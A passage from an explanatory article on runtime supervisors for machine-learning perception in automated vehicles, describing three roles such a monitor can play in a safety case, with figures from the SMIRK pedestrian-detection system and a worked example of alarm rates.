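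They recommend that developers who use such a detector anyway write its requirements as numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, since no one can test a requirement for "a robust detector".

### Three roles in a safety case

A supervisor needs the strongest evidence when the system would fail a safety requirement without it, because it is then the main means of reducing risk. SMIRK relies on its supervisor in this way to limit ghost braking. In the independent test, the supervisor removed 93% of the false detections within 80 metres, which resembles medium diagnostic coverage. But the outliers in that test were two simulated shapes, and the autoencoder might score an animal or a bin bag as more like a pedestrian.

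A supervisor can be added as extra protection to a system that already meets its requirements. The safety case then doesn't depend on how many errors the supervisor catches, and developers mainly have to show that it does no harm. Hodge and colleagues' overlapping monitors could work this way, if the safety case still holds when any one of them fails. SMIRK's supervisor would not qualify, because it made the system miss pedestrians within 50 metres almost 18 times as often.

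The third role is to check the assumptions of the safety case, as in the parking example and in UL 4600's performance indicators. The alarm rate matters more here than any single alarm. Suppose a safety case assumes that one image in 1,000 comes from outside the planned conditions, and a supervisor flags 80% of those and 1% of all others. The supervisor should raise about 1,080 alarms per 100,000 images. If the true share of outside images grows to one in 100, it will raise about 1,790. Most of the alarms are false in both cases, but developers could tell from the increase that their assumption no longer holds.

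This works only if the threshold stays fixed, because a self-adjusting threshold, like the one Atarmla analysed, would hide the change. Somebody also has to act on the result, by restricting where the system may operate or by revising the safety case. An uncertainty score seems best suited to this role, because it does not have to catch every error or react within a fraction of a second. But this role also offers the least protection to the person in front of the car, since the developers may not learn that an assumption was wrong until after many trips.
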